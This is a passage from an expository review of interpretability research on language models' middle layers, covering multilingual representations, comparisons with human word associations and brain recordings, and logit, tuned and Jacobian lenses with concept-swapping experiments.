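The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English shows that a shared region does not have to be English, but this result does not establish what happens in Llama 2. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that Shani and Basirat (2025) found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers and that researchers have not reached a consensus.

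Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three of them to the same vectors. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was a lens with an added map trained to match the model's final output. The third did not use the vocabulary. It fitted a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of points, to each language's vectors and calculated which distribution a new vector most likely came from.

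On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods did. In Llama 3.1, between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, it still strongly favoured English while the clouds already favoured the language of the question. In single-word translation, English was a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in Aya 23 or Apertus, which have better multilingual abilities. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a vector's language directly.

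"Working in English" could therefore mean that the vector's nearest words in the vocabulary are English, or that the vector lies among the vectors of English sentences. There is good evidence for the first in models trained mostly on English, and weaker evidence for the second. Neither would show that the model translates its input into English sentences.

### When the output language becomes fixed

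Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied when a model determines the language of its output and when it determines the content. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last token's vector from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful run on a different passage. If the control works just as well, the vector transfers no content.

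At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, a vector from a run with English output made the failing run produce English, whichever passage the vector came from. Content began to carry over at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the vector came from the same question, but stayed near the 25% expected from guessing when it came from another question. In the other two models, the output language also carried over before the content did.

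| Model | Output switches to English | Content carries over | Output switches between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Layer 16 (47%) | Layer 17 (50%) | Layer 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Layer 18 (56%) | Layer 19 (59%) | Layer 28 (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 13 (41%) | Layer 14 (44%) | Layer 24 (75%) |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts with English as a default, then adds the content, and sets the actual language last. However, the copied vectors in the first column came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows when such a request can be transferred, but not that every translation passes through English. The last column is also uncertain, because in Gemma the switch between related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, succeeded in only 6% to 7% of cases.

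Dumas and colleagues used a similar method with single words in Llama 2 7B. Copying a vector at layer 12 or later could change the output language from Chinese to Italian, but the concept itself carried over only from about layer 16. Both studies found a language signal in earlier layers than the content. They differ on whether a language other than English can be set that early, and the answer may depend on the task and on how similar the languages are. Dumas and colleagues also mention a study of factual questions that found the opposite order.

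### Language-specific information at every depth

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that the middle layers are neutral between languages. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. At every layer, they mean-pooled each sentence, standardised the results and averaged them by language to get three centroids. They then checked which centroid each sentence was closest to.

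At every layer, at least 96% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centroid. In a neutral layer, all three versions of a sentence should be about equally far from each centroid. At layer 8, halfway through the model, the share of sentences closest to their own language's centroid was 99.7% for Portuguese, 98.4% for Spanish and 99.1% for French. The plotted groups overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at layer 16 but were still distinct. On transcripts of TED talks, the lowest share for any language and layer was 92%.

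Martins and Dunn also trained a linear classifier on each layer to identify more than 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences from each. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language. The average F1 was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Some of this success probably comes from the writing system. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several other languages, scored about 0.75.

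Another test used 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans towards Spanish, which fits the result at layer 10, where 90% of the sentences were closest to the Spanish centroid. But at layer 8, 77% were closest to the Portuguese centroid, and at layer 15, all of them were closest to the French one, even when they followed a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches and the test sentences from news sources, so the distances probably reflect style or length as well as language.

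Other studies support the main finding, which does not depend on this test. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that language identity was clear from very early layers through the rest of the network. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onward. Yang and colleagues found that the middle layers of this same model group requests by meaning.

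*CLaS-Bench* also reports that the vectors for different languages become steadily less similar with depth, and concludes that early layers are language-neutral and later ones language-specific. This fits poorly with the strong grouping by language that Yang and colleagues found in the early layers. One possible reason is that early-layer vectors share a large component across all languages, which keeps their cosine similarity high despite their differences.

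### Aligned but still distinguishable

Translations can lie close together even though a classifier can always tell their languages apart. Suppose a sentence's vector has only two numbers. The first represents content and is positive for squares and negative for motorcycles. The second represents language and is positive for English and negative for German. With one sentence on each topic in each language, the distances from the English sentence about squares to the other three are as follows.

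| | Early or late layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Distance to its German translation | 6 | 2 |
| Distance to the English sentence about motorcycles | 2 | 6 |
| Distance to the English centroid | 1 | 3 |
| Distance to the German centroid | 6.1 | 3.6 |

In the middle layer, the English sentence's vector is closest to that of its German translation, so the vectors group by meaning. But it is still closer to the English centroid than to the German one, and a classifier can identify the language from the sign of the second number alone. Language accounts for 90% of the vectors' squared length in the early layer and 10% in the middle one, yet the classifier is right every time in both.

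Martins and Dunn compared sentences with centroids, which average out the content, rather than with their translations, so their tests would give almost the same result whether or not a layer groups translations together. Their results rule out the claim that the middle layers discard the language, but not the claim that translations are more alike there. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that these layers may also hold language-independent concepts. Harrasse and colleagues found that multilingual features peaked in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B too, so both patterns occur in the same model.

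Tezuka and Inoue's method is even less sensitive to language. It finds neighbours within English and German separately, so adding the same vector to every German sentence would not change the result. The overlap could be perfect even if the two languages were far apart.

In the two-number example, subtracting each language's average would turn both versions of the sentence about squares into (3, 0). This works because translation there moves every sentence by the same amount in the same direction, which real translations may not do. *Beyond Accuracy* describes two ways to find the directions that separate languages. The first uses only the average vector of each language, so with eleven languages it can find at most ten directions. The second compares the translations of each problem separately, which can reveal directions that don't appear in the averages.

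Learning another language can also change how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. A bilingual model could place the English concept "wedding dress" at a different point between red and white than an English-only model did, even after the two models' English token embeddings had been aligned. Across 32 comparisons, these differences were larger than those between separate English-only models, and on average they were largest in the middle layers. If the second language moves individual concepts in different directions, subtracting one average per language cannot undo the effect.

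## Comparisons with human word associations and brain activity

Researchers also test whether a layer treats two words as similar when people do, which translations do not show. They compare similarities between a model's word vectors with those derived from human word associations, or they use a layer's vectors to predict the brain activity of people who hear or read the same text. The middle layers often match brain activity best. In the word comparisons, the best layer depends heavily on how researchers extract the vectors.

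### Word associations

In a free association task, people see a cue such as "dog" and respond with the first words that come to mind. Small World of Words, a large collection of human associations, has three responses per cue from each of about 100 people, according to *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026). Two cues count as similar if they tend to get the same responses, so "dog" and "cat" are similar if people answer both with "pet" and "fur", even if nobody answers "dog" with "cat". A researcher can correlate these similarities with the cosine similarities at each layer.

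Schiekiera and colleagues used this design with associations from language models instead of people. They gave 5,000 common English nouns to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared each model's responses with its own vectors. Their results therefore show how well a model's answers reflect its layers, but not how well those layers match human associations.

The models did two tasks. In forced choice, each prompt contained a cue and up to 16 other nouns, and the model picked the two nouns most closely related to the cue. Comparing one cue with all the other nouns took 313 trials. In free association, the model named five words for each cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. They counted how often each cue led to each response, gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues, and calculated the cosine between the cues' weighted counts.

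They also extracted each word's vector in four ways. In one, they averaged it over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word. In the other three, they took it from a single prompt, which was either "What is the meaning of the word …?" or the instructions for one of the two tasks.

Averaged over models, layers and extraction methods, similarities between the models' word vectors correlated at 0.43 with their forced-choice responses and 0.18 with their free associations. FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, reached 0.20 on free association, so the models' free associations matched their own vectors no better than they matched FastText's. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the low free-association correlation to sparse data, since a free response can be any word and two related cues may share few responses.

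The best layer depended on the extraction method, even with the same models and associations. Forced choice matched the vectors best at about 30% of the model's depth with the three prompts and at about 72% with averaged sentences, so neither peak was in the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that averaging mixes a word's senses and topics.

The closest neighbours matched less well than the correlation might suggest. For forced choice, the neighbourhood overlap was 0.20 with five neighbours, so on average only one of a word's five nearest neighbours was the same in both spaces. The overlap was 0.29 with 200 neighbours. Both values are far above the chance levels of 0.001 and 0.04, especially the value for five neighbours. Free association did nearly as well with five neighbours, at 0.18, despite its much lower correlation over all pairs. It seems to capture a word's closest relatives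 but provide little information about words that are further apart.

These results may partly apply to people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes earlier work in which people gave considerably more diverse responses than models did. Yet relatedness scores calculated from the models' associations agreed with human judgements nearly as well as scores calculated from human associations.

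### Human ratings of words

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes to predict each of 58 word features from every layer of ten models, half of them decoder-only. Most of the feature data came from people, such as ratings of how concrete or pleasant a word is and the time people take to recognise it.

Word frequency was easiest to read from the early layers, while concreteness and emotional tone peaked later. This order was similar across models, but the locations of the peaks were less clear. Vectors for words without context gave later peaks. Vectors taken from sentences or a prompt gave flatter curves that stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network, so the exact position of their highest point means little.

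Tikhomirova and Wulff also report that the last layer was never the best for any feature in any model. They compared layers by selectivity, the probe's R² on the real ratings minus its R² on shuffled ones. R² is negative when predictions are worse than guessing the average, and the shuffled scores went as low as −0.58. Subtracting a negative score raises selectivity, so a layer can score higher because its probe overfits. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.50 on real ratings and −0.30 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.80, while a layer with 0.55 and −0.10 has only 0.65.

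In the bidirectional models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain R². In the decoder-only models, it contained less than 1% by both measures, so the evidence that the last layers are rarely the best is much stronger for those models.

### Predicting brain recordings

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from one layer's vectors. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, proceeded as follows:

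1. They took recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories.
2. They ran the words of the stories through a model and stored each word's vector at every layer, with at least 256 tokens of context.
3. They converted the vectors to the slower rate of the scans and added delays of one to four scans, because blood flow lags behind brain activity.
4. They fitted a ridge regression for each voxel and measured the correlation between its predictions and the real signal.

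For voxel v and layer l, the prediction at scan t is

`y_v(t) = Σ_τ w_(v,τ) · x_l(t − τ)`

where `x_l` is the converted vector, τ runs over the four delays and `w` holds the fitted weights. Averaging the correlations over voxels gives one score per layer.

Cheng and Antonello appear to have been the first to link this brain score to intrinsic dimension in language models, though researchers had found a similar link in vision models. Across the layers of three OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between dimension and brain score was 0.85. To compare models of different widths, they divided the dimension by the logarithm of the vector's length.

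Cheng and Antonello also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. Both curves rose, and both peaks moved before settling at layer 13 of 32. The architecture stayed the same, so layer position alone cannot explain the match. In OPT-1.3B, the brain score peaked later, at layer 17 of 24, where a trained lens also began to predict the next token much better. They conclude that a model first builds abstract features and then turns them into a prediction.

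The evidence came from four models in two families and depended somewhat on how dimension was measured. The participation ratio, which counts how many principal directions share the variance, was strongly related to brain scores in OPT but not in Pythia (−0.05).

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello extended the work to six language models, three speech models and recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. In the language models, the best layer for predicting brain activity was 40% to 70% of the way through, usually within one layer of the one where dimension peaked. The last layer always predicted the next token best, so accuracy at that task cannot explain why the middle layers match brain activity better.

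A control experiment tested whether a high dimension alone is enough to produce a good match with fMRI data. Each word was given a random vector, which was expanded into as many as 2,048 random features. Once the intrinsic dimension passed about 150, the correlation with fMRI levelled off at around 0.04, while the best layers of real models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. A high dimension is therefore more likely to be a by-product of representing many features of language than the cause of the match.

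### How general the middle-layer advantage is

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and showed that the pattern extends well beyond OPT and Pythia. Most of the studies of text models found the best match in intermediate layers, a range that often reaches well past the midpoint. The match peaked about three quarters of the way through OPT models, but relatively early in LLaMA models, where it then declined slowly. Because the studies used different recordings and methods, López-Cardona and colleagues treat the pattern as qualitative.

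*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) analysed brain recordings of seven Japanese speakers who talked with someone outside the scanner. The match between Llama-3.1 and brain activity, averaged over the cortex, also peaked in intermediate layers, both when participants spoke and when they listened. It improved when the model received more of the preceding dialogue. The match was strongly related to intrinsic dimension, except with very little context. In the primary auditory cortex, however, the match during listening tended to rise again near the output.

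Other studies have conflicting results. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that brain scores in decoder-only models rose with depth, and most peaked at the last layer. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a U-shaped curve in multilingual BERT, with the lowest scores in the middle layers.

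The layer that best matches brain activity may also change within a fraction of a second. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares the order of a model's layers with the order in which brain responses unfold after a word. The two orders were more similar in larger models and with longer contexts. fMRI is too slow to show such timing differences between layers.

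### Sentence length, position and word rate

Brain signals change slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a regression can do well just by identifying the passage. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three widely used sets of recordings, using a baseline that represented only which moments were close together in the same text, with no information about the words. When they shuffled the data before splitting it, this baseline predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better.

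Keeping each passage, sentence or story together removed the baseline's advantage and changed which layers of GPT-2 XL did best. The last column gives the share of GPT-2 XL's success that simpler features could explain after this correction.

| Recordings | Best layers, shuffled | Best layers, kept together | Explained by simpler features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI | Early and late | Middle | Over 85% |
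| Single sentences, electrodes | Later middle | Early middle | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | Later middle | Early | Nearly 100% |

The simpler features were position in the text, word rate, and fixed word vectors for the passages. Word frequency could have a similar effect, because it is easy to read from the early layers and a regression could use it to predict any brain response that depends on how common a word is.

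For the passages, the correction strengthens the evidence for the middle layers. It may also explain Parra's result, because that study had 243 sentences and six participants, the same numbers as one of the two passage experiments. If the study's data splits separated sentences from the same passage, the splits would favour late layers.

Even an untrained model can match brain activity through such features. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens in GPT-2 XL with random weights. The model's first feed-forward network gives each token's vector a slightly positive average, so the sum over a sentence increases with its length in tokens. Sentence length and position accounted for essentially all of the untrained model's success on the passages.

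A feature that every layer encodes equally well raises the whole curve without creating a peak, so length or position need not cause the peak in the middle. In Feghhi and colleagues' untrained models, the best layer was layer 5 or earlier in 19 of 20 runs, so these features alone did not usually favour the middle of the network.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three sets of recordings, which do not include the podcasts that Cheng and Antonello used. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled the data. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) reports that a match remained in two language regions after controlling for next-word prediction and information about individual words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) found that models trained to match the brain less well did worse on linguistic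 tasks than control models. The match therefore probably reflects more than length and position, but its size can be misleading.

### Shared information without shared organisation

An encoding model is in effect a probe with brain signals as its labels, so it can predict those signals well even if the information it uses barely affects the distances between vectors. A high score at the peak in intrinsic dimension therefore does not show that texts form clear groups there. For example, if a voxel responds only when a story mentions a place, the regression needs just one direction that separates places from everything else. The layer and the brain both carry information about places in this case, but they may organise it differently.

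Studies of vision models show the limits of judging a model by how well it fits human judgements or brain activity. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to human similarity judgements and used each one to simulate new judgements. The model that best fitted the simulated data was not always the one that had produced them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compares vision models that predict a brain region equally well and finds that they can differ sharply in how closely they match other regions.

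Comparing similarities directly, without a regression, only partly solves the problem. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects in different ways can still get a high similarity score when the features they use are correlated in the chosen images.

Average similarities can also hide differences in context. People might answer "mouse" with both "cheese" and "keyboard", and the association counts combine the two senses, as does averaging the word's vectors over 50 sentences. A layer that gave "mouse" the same vector in every sentence could match such data as well as a layer that separated the animal from the computer device.

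The brain scores for the short passages have a similar weakness, because a model could score almost as well without distinguishing between senses of a word, such as the two meanings of "mouse". Feghhi and colleagues first predicted the recordings from sentence length, position and one fixed vector per word, which gave an average R² of 0.0322. Adding separate vectors for each sense of a word raised this only to 0.0329, while GPT-2 XL alone reached 0.0343. The gain from adding senses may be small because the passages contain few ambiguous words.

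## Reading middle layers through the output vocabulary

A lens turns a middle-layer vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can read the top-scoring tokens as a description of what the vector holds, whereas brain scores and word associations only rate the layer. Different lenses can give very different tokens for the same vector, so the choice of lens can change what the middle layers appear to do.

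### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which appeared in earlier sections. It dates from a 2020 blog post and applies the model's usual output steps to a vector from layer l:

`p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))`

The Hugging Face community article *J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15 upwards, the top words were at first fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

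The model may have identified the spider earlier but stored it in different coordinates from those of the output, so the unembedding matrix does not pick it up. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the rows of `W_U` for "spider" and "been" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A middle layer stores the idea of a spider as (0, 1), and the later layers add twice the second number to the first, giving (2, 1). The model's top word is then "spider", but the logit lens applied to the middle layer gives "been" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0.

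### A trained correction

The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

`p = softmax(W_U · norm((I + A_l) · h_l + b_l))`

Training adjusts the matrix `A_l` and the constants `b_l` to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. If both are zero, the method is the same as the logit lens.

Lombardo and colleagues trained such lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest models, the trained lens's top token at layer 1 matched the final prediction at about 20% of positions, while the logit lens's top token almost never matched it until the last part of the network.

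They also used the lenses to find the three phases that the first section mentioned. For each layer, they took the k directions that `A_l` corrects most strongly and compared them with those of the next layer:

`similarity = (1/k) · Σ cos θ_r`

The `θ_r` are the angles between the two sets of directions, so a similarity of 1 means that both layers hold the predictive information along the same directions. The similarity rose over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level through the middle phase and fell over the last 21%. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the early layers supply candidates for the next token, the middle phase narrows them down and the last phase aligns the selected candidate with the unembedding matrix.

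Their procedure looks for one boundary in each half of the network, so it would divide any model into three phases. The shape of the curve is better evidence of three phases, and it was similar whether k was 1% or 50% of the vector's length. But `A_l` contains only corrections, so these directions don't show information about the next token that already matches the output's coordinates.

A lens trained to predict the output can also succeed by guessing from which words tend to follow the current one, and this may account for some of the 20% at layer 1. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from `b_l`, which is the same for every input. `b_l` cannot fully explain Lombardo and colleagues' result, because no single token makes up 20% of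 ordinary text. The two results may differ because of the models or how the lenses were trained.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a lens that does not learn to predict anything. It measures how a small change to a middle-layer vector moves the vector at the end of the network:

`J_l = average of ∂h_L(t') / ∂h_l(t)`

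The average covers about 1,000 texts, every position t in them, and every position t' from t onwards. `J_l` is a matrix known as a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector for each unit of a very small change in coordinate j at layer l. The lens then applies the usual output steps:

`p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))`

In the two-number example, `J_l` has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). It turns (0, 1) into (2, 1), so the lens gives "spider". Real layers are not linear, and the effect of a small change varies between texts. Averaging keeps a direction's usual effect and cancels much of what happens in only one context.

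On the Gemma prompt, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, well before the logit lens showed it. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts required the model to infer "red" from "Mars".

| Lens | Top words on the Mars prompt | Match with the model's next token |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Word fragments below 58% depth, then "Mars" and "red" | Usually second |
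| Tuned | "red" from 38% depth onwards | Best |
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Worst at most depths |

Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most often and the tuned lens least often. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was sometimes small. Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model's prediction had settled on "red" by 38% depth and that the remaining layers did little.

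In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how a trained lens differs from the Jacobian. When a vector represents Mars, a trained lens learns to predict what the final layer usually holds, including anything the later layers compute from "Mars". The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change, which does not trigger those further steps, so it stays closer to what the vector represents now.

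The logit lens decodes only the next word, whereas the Jacobian lens also counts effects on much later words. This matters because a model may recall "basketball" after reading "Michael Jordan" even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position recovered intermediate steps only slightly better than the logit lens.

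### Noise, concepts and output

Gurnee and colleagues report three bands of layers in Claude models. In about the first 38% of layers, the top-ranked vocabulary words are mostly noise. From there to about 92% of the way through the model, they often name topics or intermediate results that appear in neither the input nor the output. In the last few layers, they are predictions of the next token.

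In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it gave "edly", the rest of the word. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers.

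Several statistics change at roughly the same depths. In the middle band, the top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as expected if it describes a topic. Near the output, it changes from token to token, and its agreement with the model's prediction rises steeply. These boundaries are approximate, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers and some models changed more gradually.

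These statistics all depend on the lens, so the noise in the early layers could mean that the lens fails there. To check this, the researchers replaced a country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries:

`(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A`

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and measured where each layer's vector lay on the line between the results for pure B and pure A. In the early layers, the vector moved smoothly along this line as α increased. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one end and then jumped to the other. This test does not use the lens, so the change at that depth is in the model itself. But the test only shows where the model settles on one country, and the early layers could still hold concepts that the lens does not detect.

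The band differs from the middle phase that Lombardo and colleagues found, which ran from about 20% to 79% of the depth. They studied different models and tracked information about the next token, so there is no reason to expect the same boundaries.

### Do the layers share coordinates?

If all layers used the output's coordinates, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens would assign each word the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two directions were almost at right angles in the first third of the network. The average cosine between them rose to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% depth and approached 1 at the end. Even at 0.7, the two lenses rarely agreed on the top word, and the logit lens became useful only from about 62% depth. The model therefore seems to approach the output's coordinates gradually.

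Neither the tuned lens nor the logit lens was readable in the early layers, even though their directions there had a cosine of about 0.9. They agreed because the tuned lens's matrix made almost no correction in those layers.

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, work out mathematically when readings from different layers are comparable. Suppose a researcher chooses a set of words and writes a vector as `h = E · c + r`. The columns of E are the vectors for the chosen words, c holds the amount of each word, and r is the remainder that these words cannot express. If `Uᵀ · h` is the reading, its error is at most

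`ε · ‖c‖ + ‖U‖ · ‖r‖`

where ε measures how far U is from recovering the amounts exactly when there is no remainder. If 90% of a vector's squared length lies outside the chosen words, r is about 95% as long as the vector itself, and the guarantee is worth little. The reading may still be accurate, since this is only an upper limit. But a word's score can change between layers just because the remainder has changed.

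### Swapping one word for another

A word can be readable without the model using it, as with the probes in earlier sections. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging words inside the model. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". The vector's coordinates along them are `c = V⁺ · h`, where `V⁺` is the pseudoinverse of V, and the researchers swapped these coordinates:

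`h' = h + V · (swap(c) − c)`

The swap exchanges a vector's coordinates for two words and leaves everything at right angles to those two directions the same. A vector with a coordinate of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" ends up with 1 and 5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of cases with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

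In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word (such as "ant") took effect earlier than swapping the answer (such as "6"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the intermediate word is a separate step. If the direction for "ant" just contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well, so in those cases the intermediate word's direction may contain some of the answer's.

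The same direction can serve several tasks. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the capital, language and continent that Sonnet 4.5 gave. But the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word had been weak before the swap.

Some tasks did not depend on these words. After a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Sonnet 4.5 then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language in a form that the swap doesn't change. A probe that identifies the language at every layer, like Martins and Dunn's, could be detecting either form.

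The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Many of the tests that earlier sections used to compare layers are like these last two, so a layer could do well on them whether or not the lens reveals readable concepts there.

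### A few words in a large vector

The lens has one direction for each token, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the vector, so combinations of these directions can describe any vector, including a meaningless one. In two dimensions, for example, adding positive multiples of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) can produce every point in the plane, but using only one of the three at a time produces only the points on three rays.

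Gurnee and colleagues use the same idea to limit what counts as readable. Their "J-space" contains only vectors that are sums of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Despite the name, it is not a subspace, because the sum of two such vectors may need 50 directions.

They chose the limit by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the description of a vector less than a random direction would. In the middle band, this typically happened after about 25 directions, when the words explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. But nearest neighbours and intrinsic dimension depend on the whole vector, so a layer with readable concepts can still place texts with similar meanings far apart.

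The part that can be read as words still has a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. Word directions explained only 10% to 15% of these vectors' variance, but swapping that part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers also held the word coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through those coordinates.

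Many of the lens's top 25 words can reflect a single idea. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many were in the top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared anywhere in the middle band, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. The vector seems to represent the category, which raises the scores of all its members. After a single colour word, most of the animals disappeared from the top 25.

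These limits apply to the vector at one position. Attention can still retrieve earlier words from their own positions, so a word that has left the top 25 is still available to the model.

### What later layers amplify

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the next feed-forward network responds to a word direction v of length 1:

`gain = ‖FFN(v)‖ / (median of ‖FFN(u)‖ over random directions u)`

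The gain was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the output. It stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write. The researchers take this as a sign that many later parts of the model use these words.

Some amplification is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later layers. The test also feeds in each direction alone, whereas a real vector contains many other things that could change the response. In global workspace theory, the theory behind the paper's title, a shared store sends information to all of the brain's specialised modules. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, also writing in the *External commentary*, argue that a broad influence on later computation is not the same thing if the model has no clearly separate modules.

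### The directions around the prediction

A vector can also be divided according to what the model is about to say. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, did this with eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The prediction direction is the row of `W_U` for the token that the model finally predicts. Guda splits each vector into four parts at right angles to each other:

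`h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F`

The first part, `h_P`, lies along the prediction direction. `h_D` covers the few remaining directions in which the prompts differ most, `h_S` covers the next few, and `h_F` covers the thousands that are left.

On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the first three parts together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was. Disturbing `h_D` changed the output immediately and often changed how the model framed the task, while disturbing `h_S` changed the output only several tokens later. The model also needed `h_F` at every step, although most directions in it have little to do with the next token. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that most of the vector lies outside the readable words, and is a reason not to treat that part as noise.

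The prediction direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance. Researchers often plot the top two of these directions to show how texts group at a layer, but such a plot could miss most of what determines the next token.

`h_D` and `h_S` are both orthogonal to the prediction by construction, although Guda describes them as close to it, and the order between them depends on variance. The method also allows each of them only 2 to 12 directions, which may be partly why they are small in every model. Much of the average vector shared by all prompts can end up in `h_F`, so disturbing `h_F` may do damage by moving the shared offset that causes anisotropy, not only by disrupting computation.

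### What the lens can miss

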